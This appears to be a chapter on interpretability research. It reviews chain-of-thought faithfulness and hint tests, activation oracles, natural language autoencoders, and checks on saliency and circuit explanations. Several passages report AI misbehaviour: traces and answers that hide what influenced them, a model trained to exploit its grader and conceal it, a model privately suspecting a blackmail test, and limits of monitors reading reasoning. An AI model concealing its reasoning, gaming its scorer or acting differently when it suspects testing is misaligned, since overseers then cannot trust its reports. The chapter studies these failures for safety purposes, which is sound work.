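For now, Anthropic's team has followed DeepMind's in putting less effort into a complete account. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that full decomposition had been the team's main long-term aim, but that it had shifted its priorities towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less to read. Another is that several models have recently attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such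 cases want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what led it to act, and they may be able to find out without an account of every neuron.

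## Explanations written in words

Most people would rather read a sentence than an attribution graph, and language models can write explanations on request. A written explanation can be an account the model gives after answering, the reasoning trace it writes while working towards an answer, or a description of its activations by a second model trained for that purpose. All three read much alike, but each relates to the model's computation in a different way, so different evidence would be needed to show that each is wrong.

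### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer instead shows two calculations running side by side, with no carried 1. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

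The last-digit step was also active where no sum was written, such as when the model predicted 1995 as the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When the researchers replaced this step with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

The researchers think the model learned a way of adding because that helped it predict text containing sums, and separately learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions. Nothing in that process makes the description match the method. Haiku's account is therefore plausible but not faithful, like the "memorised list" explanation of the symmetry network.

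An account like this can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a similar case that differed in one or two respects, such as the patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of correct guesses without and with the explanation, the score is

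$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

which is the fraction of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes on balance. A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 0.3. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They helped much more with diabetes (0.43 on average) than with moral dilemmas (0.06).

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

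Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The unrelated model's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, although it had no information about the first model except its answer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what any competent reader could guess about why someone would give that answer. The remaining advantage is evidence that models have some information about themselves. Some of it may come from access to their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such traces, had an advantage too.

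The same model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats a question, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against judging an explanation's faithfulness from a single run. It also warns that asking for an explanation can make the answer less accurate.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

In a more direct test of self-knowledge, researchers find the direction for a concept, such as volcanoes, and add it to the model's activations while it reads a conversation about something else. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. If it reports an intrusive idea about volcanoes, that idea can't have come from the conversation. Models can sometimes name the injected concept, and in October 2025 Anthropic's team announced on the Transformer Circuits Thread that it had found evidence of introspection.

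If a model only names the concept, that is weak evidence, because adding a direction for volcanoes makes a model more likely to write about volcanoes whatever the question. The evidence is stronger if the model reports that something is there before identifying it.

Even a model that can observe some of its states may be unable to observe most of them. According to the summary on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the study that introduced the J-lens found that Claude can report on a small, privileged set of representations, with a much larger volume of automatic processing underneath. That could explain the addition example if the rough estimate and the last-digit step are both automatic. Nobody has shown that they are, and the addition study used an older model.

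### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the trace can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Even so, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can misrepresent the computation, each of which needs its own test.

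| What may be wrong | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on its answer early, and the trace only justifies it | Plant a hint in the question | The answer follows the hint, but the trace doesn't mention it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or alter steps in the trace | The answer doesn't change as those steps imply it should |
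| The wording carries a hidden message | Reword the trace without changing its meaning | The model does worse at the task |

The best-known figures come from the hint test. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a trace's length is no evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. When the models learned to exploit hints, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

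Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A case counted if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
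| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. In their traces, models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than deferring to a professor. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

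These percentages are rough, despite their decimal places. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. Replacing the judge with a combination of keyword search and three other models raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and raised the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%.

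Some answers may have changed by accident, in which case a trace that leaves out the hint is correct. Young's sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it changed only 186 answers. If about that many changed by accident under every hint, these changes would make up 29% of the "previous conversation" cases but only 6% of the stolen-key cases. That could account for part of the gap between the two hints.

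*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In Sarkar's terms, such a trace may be incomplete rather than incorrect. A student who hears the answer from a friend and then finds a sound proof of it could truthfully write down only the proof. This defence is weaker in Young's experiment, where the suggested answer was always wrong and no sound argument could lead to it. It also doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know whether the hint affected the answer.

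Young's most practical finding is that final answers often leave out the hint even when the trace mentions it, so people who never see the trace can miss it. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces mentioned it and none of the final answers did.

### Newer models, shorter traces

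Hint tests work only on models that fall for the hint. Mayne and colleagues note that fewer models do as they improve, which makes the tests harder to run. OpenAI used a broader set of tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A language model acting as a monitor read Astra's traces and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether added information had influenced Astra's answer.

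Astra's traces gave the monitor less information than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter, and some were empty or nearly so. The difference mostly disappeared when the traces were long, but not on every task. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in that test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found.

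Other developers report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that its Gemini 4 Argon model is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its traces remain legible. Davies and Bearman also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that people need ways to audit a model besides reading its trace.

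### When a trace is good evidence

A trace is much better evidence of a model's reasoning when the model could not have done the task without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is likely to exceed it. A model that writes out the partial products and reads them back depends on what it wrote. It could not hide those steps and still get the answer unless it encoded them in other text.

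OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can do the latter. Its *Safety overview* suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitors may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In the tests described above, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, which is a reason to keep reading traces even if a quarter or more of them leave out a hint.

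Whether a task needs a trace depends on the model. Davies and Bearman point out that Astra can do many more tasks without one than its predecessors could. A developer therefore has to check each new model, for instance by making it answer immediately and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short or inserted mistakes. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

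### Training a second model to read activations

If the model's own words are unreliable, researchers can train another model to translate its activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) further trains a language model to accept activations in its prompt, alongside an ordinary question such as "What language is this text in?" In later work, the oracle is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study.

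Training requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. They might instruct a model to keep steering a conversation toward quantum paradoxes, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing. In other exercises, the oracle classifies texts or reproduces the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The trained oracles could report information that a model had learned in later training and that was not in its prompt, even though they had never been trained on activations from such models.

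An oracle always gives an answer, and the question suggests what a good answer would look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a theory that users chose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. Rewording a question could move their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't reliable evidence that the concept is absent either, because an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

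Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rebuilds the activations from an English description instead of a list of learned features. It consists of two retrained copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

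$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2\qquad\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activations $\bar h$. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats both tools as "readers" of activations that differ in what they were trained to output.

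The verbaliser writes nonsense before training because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and imagined what a language model would be attending to. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

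### What the descriptions have found and invented

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one such message, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka, its most obvious Russian cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

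In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method, an attribution graph, supported this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

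The same descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, possibly because many of them were close to the truth. The name of the wrong chronicle misinforms the reader, but it still serves its purpose in the formula because it directs the reconstructor to activations for Korean history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a broader criticism in its title, that a description can be good enough to pick out the right activations without explaining them.

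Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. These findings concern only statements about the text, which anyone can check against the passage. People most want to check statements about the model's internal state, which can't be checked this way.

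In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since tested the method on problems like those above, including whether a hint misled a model and whether the model had made something up without saying so. They improved the results and reduced false claims by letting the autoencoder use several layers and positions, along with other changes. With longer training, scores on every test improved at first, but some later got worse.

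### Does the description add anything to the text?

Suppose an oracle reads the hospital model's activations and reports that the patient is female. If the doctor's note begins "Mrs Evans", the oracle may only have recovered the word "Mrs". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a model the original text instead of the activations. On some of the tasks that researchers had used to show that such methods work, the activations seemed to add nothing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the problem "text inversion" and offers tests designed to be harder to pass that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their standard tests.

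The method therefore has to be tested on information that the text lacks. In one experiment, the researchers investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Automated investigators equipped with a natural language autoencoder could find the hidden motive without seeing any training data. But the verbaliser had begun as a copy of the same model, so its explanations may have drawn on what it had already learned about the motive instead of on the activations. An investigator can still use these explanations to find out what the model is hiding, but they may not show whether the motive was active in a particular answer.

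Another experiment looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its response, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of tests, descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was suspicious. Descriptions indicated suspicion in only 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing tests.

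When the verbaliser recovers a contrived story, it may recognise the story as contrived whether or not Opus did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could draw its own conclusions. Their best answer is an experiment in which they changed Opus's activations. They asked Opus for an odd number, but included a hidden instruction suggesting that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. So the description had captured something that influenced the choice. The setting was artificial, however, and the researchers could not reproduce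 the original preference for even numbers on the public version of Opus. A similar edit to a rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

### Checks before relying on each one

Suppose the hospital's model rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high and, when a doctor asks why, gives chest pain as the reason. The doctor should ask more than once, since the reason may change. The hospital can then rerun the case without the chest pain, and again with a change to something the explanation left out, such as the patient's age. If the rating falls only when the chest pain is removed, the explanation is a fair guide to how the model behaves with this patient. It could still misdescribe the steps the model took, as Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 did.

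If the model wrote a trace, the staff should read it as well as the final report, and check whether the rating depends on it. If the model gives the same rating without the trace, the trace may be only a justification. If the rating does depend on the trace, they can alter a step, for example by changing a blood pressure reading in it, and see whether the rating changes accordingly.

The staff should compare a description of the activations with the patient's notes, to catch invented details, and with what another model would write from the notes alone. They should give more weight to a theme that recurs over many tokens than to a striking detail that appears once. If the description still suggests that the patient's sex raised the rating, the hospital can test that hypothesis by changing the activations.

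## Testing an explanation against the network

Anyone who has a network can check an explanation of it by running the network again, on new inputs or with altered activations. In the six-step procedure below, steps 2 and 3 test the method that produced the explanation, steps 4 and 5 test the explanation itself, and step 6 is to report whatever error remains.

Suppose the hospital's model gives one chest X-ray a 0.90 probability of heart disease. The heatmap is brightest over a watermark that one clinic prints in the corner of its X-rays, so someone explains that the model gave a high probability because of the watermark.

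### 1. Restate the explanation as a prediction

"The model focused on the watermark" is too vague to test. A testable version is that covering the watermark lowers the probability below 0.5, and that adding it to X-rays from other clinics raises their probabilities. The hospital should write down these predictions before running the tests, because people can easily reinterpret a vague claim to fit any result.

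*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recounts a complaint by the researchers Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps and pictures of network components often serve as descriptive aids without making a testable claim. Explanations of a network's internal mechanism tend to be more testable, but many still fall short.

The prediction also has to be about the same thing as the claim. For example, a probe's accuracy cannot show that the model uses a patient's sex. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that supporting that claim requires an intervention.

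*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general way to write such predictions. The explainer chooses a set of questions $q$, such as "what would the output be with the watermark covered?", and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $a_q$ is what happens when someone runs the network and $e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, the explanation's error is the average

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D(a_q,\,e(q))\bigr]$$

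Explainers don't have to use the notation, but they should be able to name the questions and the measure when asked. An explanation fails this step if nobody can describe a result that would count against it.

### 2. Run the method on a null model

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested so many spots in its brain that some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. A network with random weights can test an explanation method in the same way, because it has learned nothing for the method to explain.

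In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on heatmaps. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed greatly, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network.

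The outline of a bird stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores was soon unrelated to the original. The outline comes partly from the photograph, because the method multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the photograph and a baseline image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, think people rely on this test too much. A method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score, because two patches of unrelated noise aren't similar. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so they still barely respond to a smooth lake, and in some networks "skip connections" carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged. An accurate heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. When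 they instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a method's output but cannot rank the methods that pass.

Their point about the lower layers is weaker when every layer is random, and even then guided backpropagation's picture hardly changed. But the test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation picked out the relevant object and passed the test.

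#### Autoencoders and probes on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each learned feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which words would activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word was given new random activations.

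A random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature in it for which "responds to the word river" is a good description. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words. So they claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that a feature came from training, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

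*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Let $T$ be the method's score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ its scores on $B$ random ones. Then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which scores as high as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time:

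- Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the test tell them apart from probes on random networks.
- Probes for word types beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the location of places already did fairly well on the word embeddings, the activations that a small language model called Pythia-160m assigns to each word before its first layer. Random layers made the location harder to read, while the last trained layers were clearly better than random ones.

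The null model in the last test kept the learned embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers add. If the embeddings had been random too, it would have measured everything the model learned about places. Anyone explaining a network should therefore report which null model they used. A method fails this step if it explains the random network about as convincingly as the trained one.

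### 3. Plant a known cause

An explanation method can be sensitive to a network's weights and still identify the wrong cause of its output. Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary network, so researchers test the method on a network they have trained to rely on something they chose.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. When they added the tag to other X-rays, the network usually moved them to the pre-puberty group, which confirmed that it relied on the tag. They also trained a network that ignored the tag, and repeated the experiment with photographs of dogs. The table shows how closely each method's heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag,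 where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | X-rays, network relies on tag | X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Every method highlighted the tag when the network used it, but highlighted it nearly as much when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not use it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but worst for false alarms on X-rays, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector. The bright patch over the hospital's watermark is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network relied on the watermark. The methods also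 did poorly when the planted cause was a blurred background instead of a tag, even though the researchers knew to look for it.

#### When nobody knows what to look for

An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such X-rays, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39). Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal the problem. That seems right, because an investigator rarely has a clean network to compare with, and an untagged X-ray has no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

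They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among people told in advance about possible planted signals, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, the concept-vector method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against generalizing too far, because some explanations may work even when the signal is unknown.

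*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that tests whether looking inside a model helps anyone predict what it will do. It uses 720 small language models trained to follow hidden yes-or-no rules. Each case had ten fields, and a rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models also learned to give the true reason, others a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one explanation method, and then predicted 90 more.

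| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
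| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gave true reasons, reading them worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient methods reliably helped, and only slightly. They identified which fields the rule used considerably better than these figures suggest, but the agent also needed the exact thresholds. Scores from several other methods, such as the logit lens, depended mostly on which field was being scored rather than on whether the rule used it.

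Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes. It scored 77.1% with models that gave no reasons and 78.5% with models that gave false ones, so knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as the best access to the models' internals.

The models in *Pando* are small and their rules are artificial, so success there does not guarantee success on a commercial model. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a planted rule among ten labelled fields is unlikely to find a subtler one. A method fails this step if it misses the planted cause, or if it reports that cause in a network that does not use it.

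### 4. Intervene, and compare with a random change

The hospital can now test its prediction by greying out the watermark and running the model again. Any damage to an X-ray might lower the probability, so the hospital should also grey out patches of the same size in 20 random places. Here are two possible sets of results.

| X-ray given to the model | Possible result 1 | Possible result 2 |
|---|---|---|
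| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Watermark greyed out | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random patch greyed out (average of 20) | 0.86 | 0.45 |

In both cases, greying out the watermark lowers the probability by 0.50. In the first, greying out a random patch lowers it by only 0.04, so the watermark accounts for an extra 0.46. If none of the 20 random patches has as large an effect, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21. In the second, greying out a random patch lowers the probability by 0.45, which leaves only 0.05 for the watermark. The explanation has failed because most of the drop comes from the grey square itself.

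Even the first result could be misleading. A grey square stands out more in the dark corner of an X-ray than over the chest, and the model was not trained on any X-rays with one there. Suppose the hospital instead fills the corner with the plain dark background found on other clinics' X-rays, and the probability returns to 0.88. Then the fall was caused mostly by the grey square and hardly at all by the missing watermark.

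#### Deletion and unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the first network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

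Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on what is left, and measures how far their accuracy falls. If accuracy falls no further than after a random deletion, the explanation method has not found the pixels that matter most. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single unaveraged heatmap, but a version that squares the scores before averaging them did far better than random.

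Retraining is only a partial remedy. The hospital wants to know about the model it uses, but ROAR tests retrained models, which may have learned something different. If the watermark appeared in two corners, deleting one copy would not lower the retrained models' accuracy, because they could use the other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry heatmaps, so a method may score well because its heatmaps are smooth.

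#### The choice of replacement

If the network isn't retrained, the test result depends on what replaces the deleted part. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared over 15 heatmap methods on more than 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods that ranked highest changed with the replacement.

They proved that this happens even for a model that only multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding noise changes it in proportion to $w_i$ alone. In the first test, an input with weight 1 and value 5 therefore matters more than one with weight 3 and value 1, but in the second it matters less. Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods by the first test, and the plain gradient is among the best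 by the second.

Researchers sometimes run the test in reverse, starting from an image made entirely of replacement material and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. This "insertion" test gave much more stable rankings of explanation methods. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network was trained on, so methods score well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. They also found that networks confidently recognised objects in images made only of replacement material. None of the replacements they tested removed information well while keeping the image similar to the training images, though a replacement they designed for each network came closer.

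The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise reports that insertion, deletion and retraining tests usually rank the same methods differently. The hospital should try several plausible replacements and be suspicious of any result that appears with only one. It should also add the watermark to X-rays that lack it, which hides only one corner of the image.

Testing an explanation by setting an activation inside the network to zero may create a state that no real input produces. It is safer to replace the activation with its value on another real input. The explanation fails the test if the predicted change doesn't happen, or if random changes of the same size have as large an effect.

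### 5. Look for rival explanations that pass the same tests

Deletion and insertion tests measure only the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that they do not constrain the internal computation that produces it. Testing the internal parts helps, but a different explanation may also pass those tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that fits the hospital's model well. Suppose that neurons A and B both turn on when the watermark is present, and the model gives a high rating if either is on. A common way to test an explanation of a network's internal workings is to switch off everything the explanation leaves out and check that the output stays the same. "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B each do it" all pass this test, because either neuron is enough on its own. Changing one neuron at a time helps to tell them apart, but preferring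 the simplest explanation doesn't, because the first two are equally simple.

| Change | Actual rating | "A does it" predicts | "B does it" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present, A switched off | High | Low | High | High |
| Watermark present, B switched off | High | High | Low | High |
| No watermark, A switched on | High | High | Low | High |
| No watermark, B switched on | High | Low | High | High |

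Only the last explanation gets every row right. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts can take over the function of others. Researchers have switched off components of language models and seen other components compensate, and they call this the hydra effect.

Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence. Explanations of a network's mechanism often aren't identifiable. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through possible explanations of toy networks and found many that fitted but were incompatible with each other, even for random networks. Many remained when they required explanations to be both faithful and as small as possible.

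#### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for claiming that a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher first maps the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate steps. They then run the network on one input, replace the activations for one step with those from a different input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

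This standard means little if the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Someone might claim that the earlier network, which detects whether a row of six on/off values is symmetrical, first checks whether each mirror pair matches. A flexible enough mapping could find "the first pair matches" in the input neurons by comparing the first and last values. To "change" that step, the mapping would put in a row whose first pair doesn't match, and the network would reject it, as predicted. The score would be perfect, although the network has computed nothing at that point. The mapping did all the comparing, as an overpowered probe does when it learns a concept itself. The same method could also find the entries of a memorised list in the input neurons.

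*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as a single weighted sum compared with a cut-off. Such a mapping could not read "the first pair matches" from the two input values, because no weighted sum with one cut-off separates the matching pairs from the others. But this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts in such a simple way. If a network doesn't, the researcher could miss a step it computes.

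More tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit, so a researcher should look for an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results. If several still fit, the researcher should list them all, for example as "A, B or both". An explanation fails this step if an incompatible one fits the results equally well and the explainer presents only the one they prefer.

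### 6. Report the error and where it falls

The last step is to report how often the explanation and the network disagree, and in which cases. An overall figure can hide a concentration of errors, as it did for the recently self-employed applicants in the loan example. The figure also needs to be compared with that of a very simple explanation. If a bank's model approves 90% of applicants, then "it approves everyone" matches 90% of its decisions, so an elaborate rule that matches 92% explains very little more.

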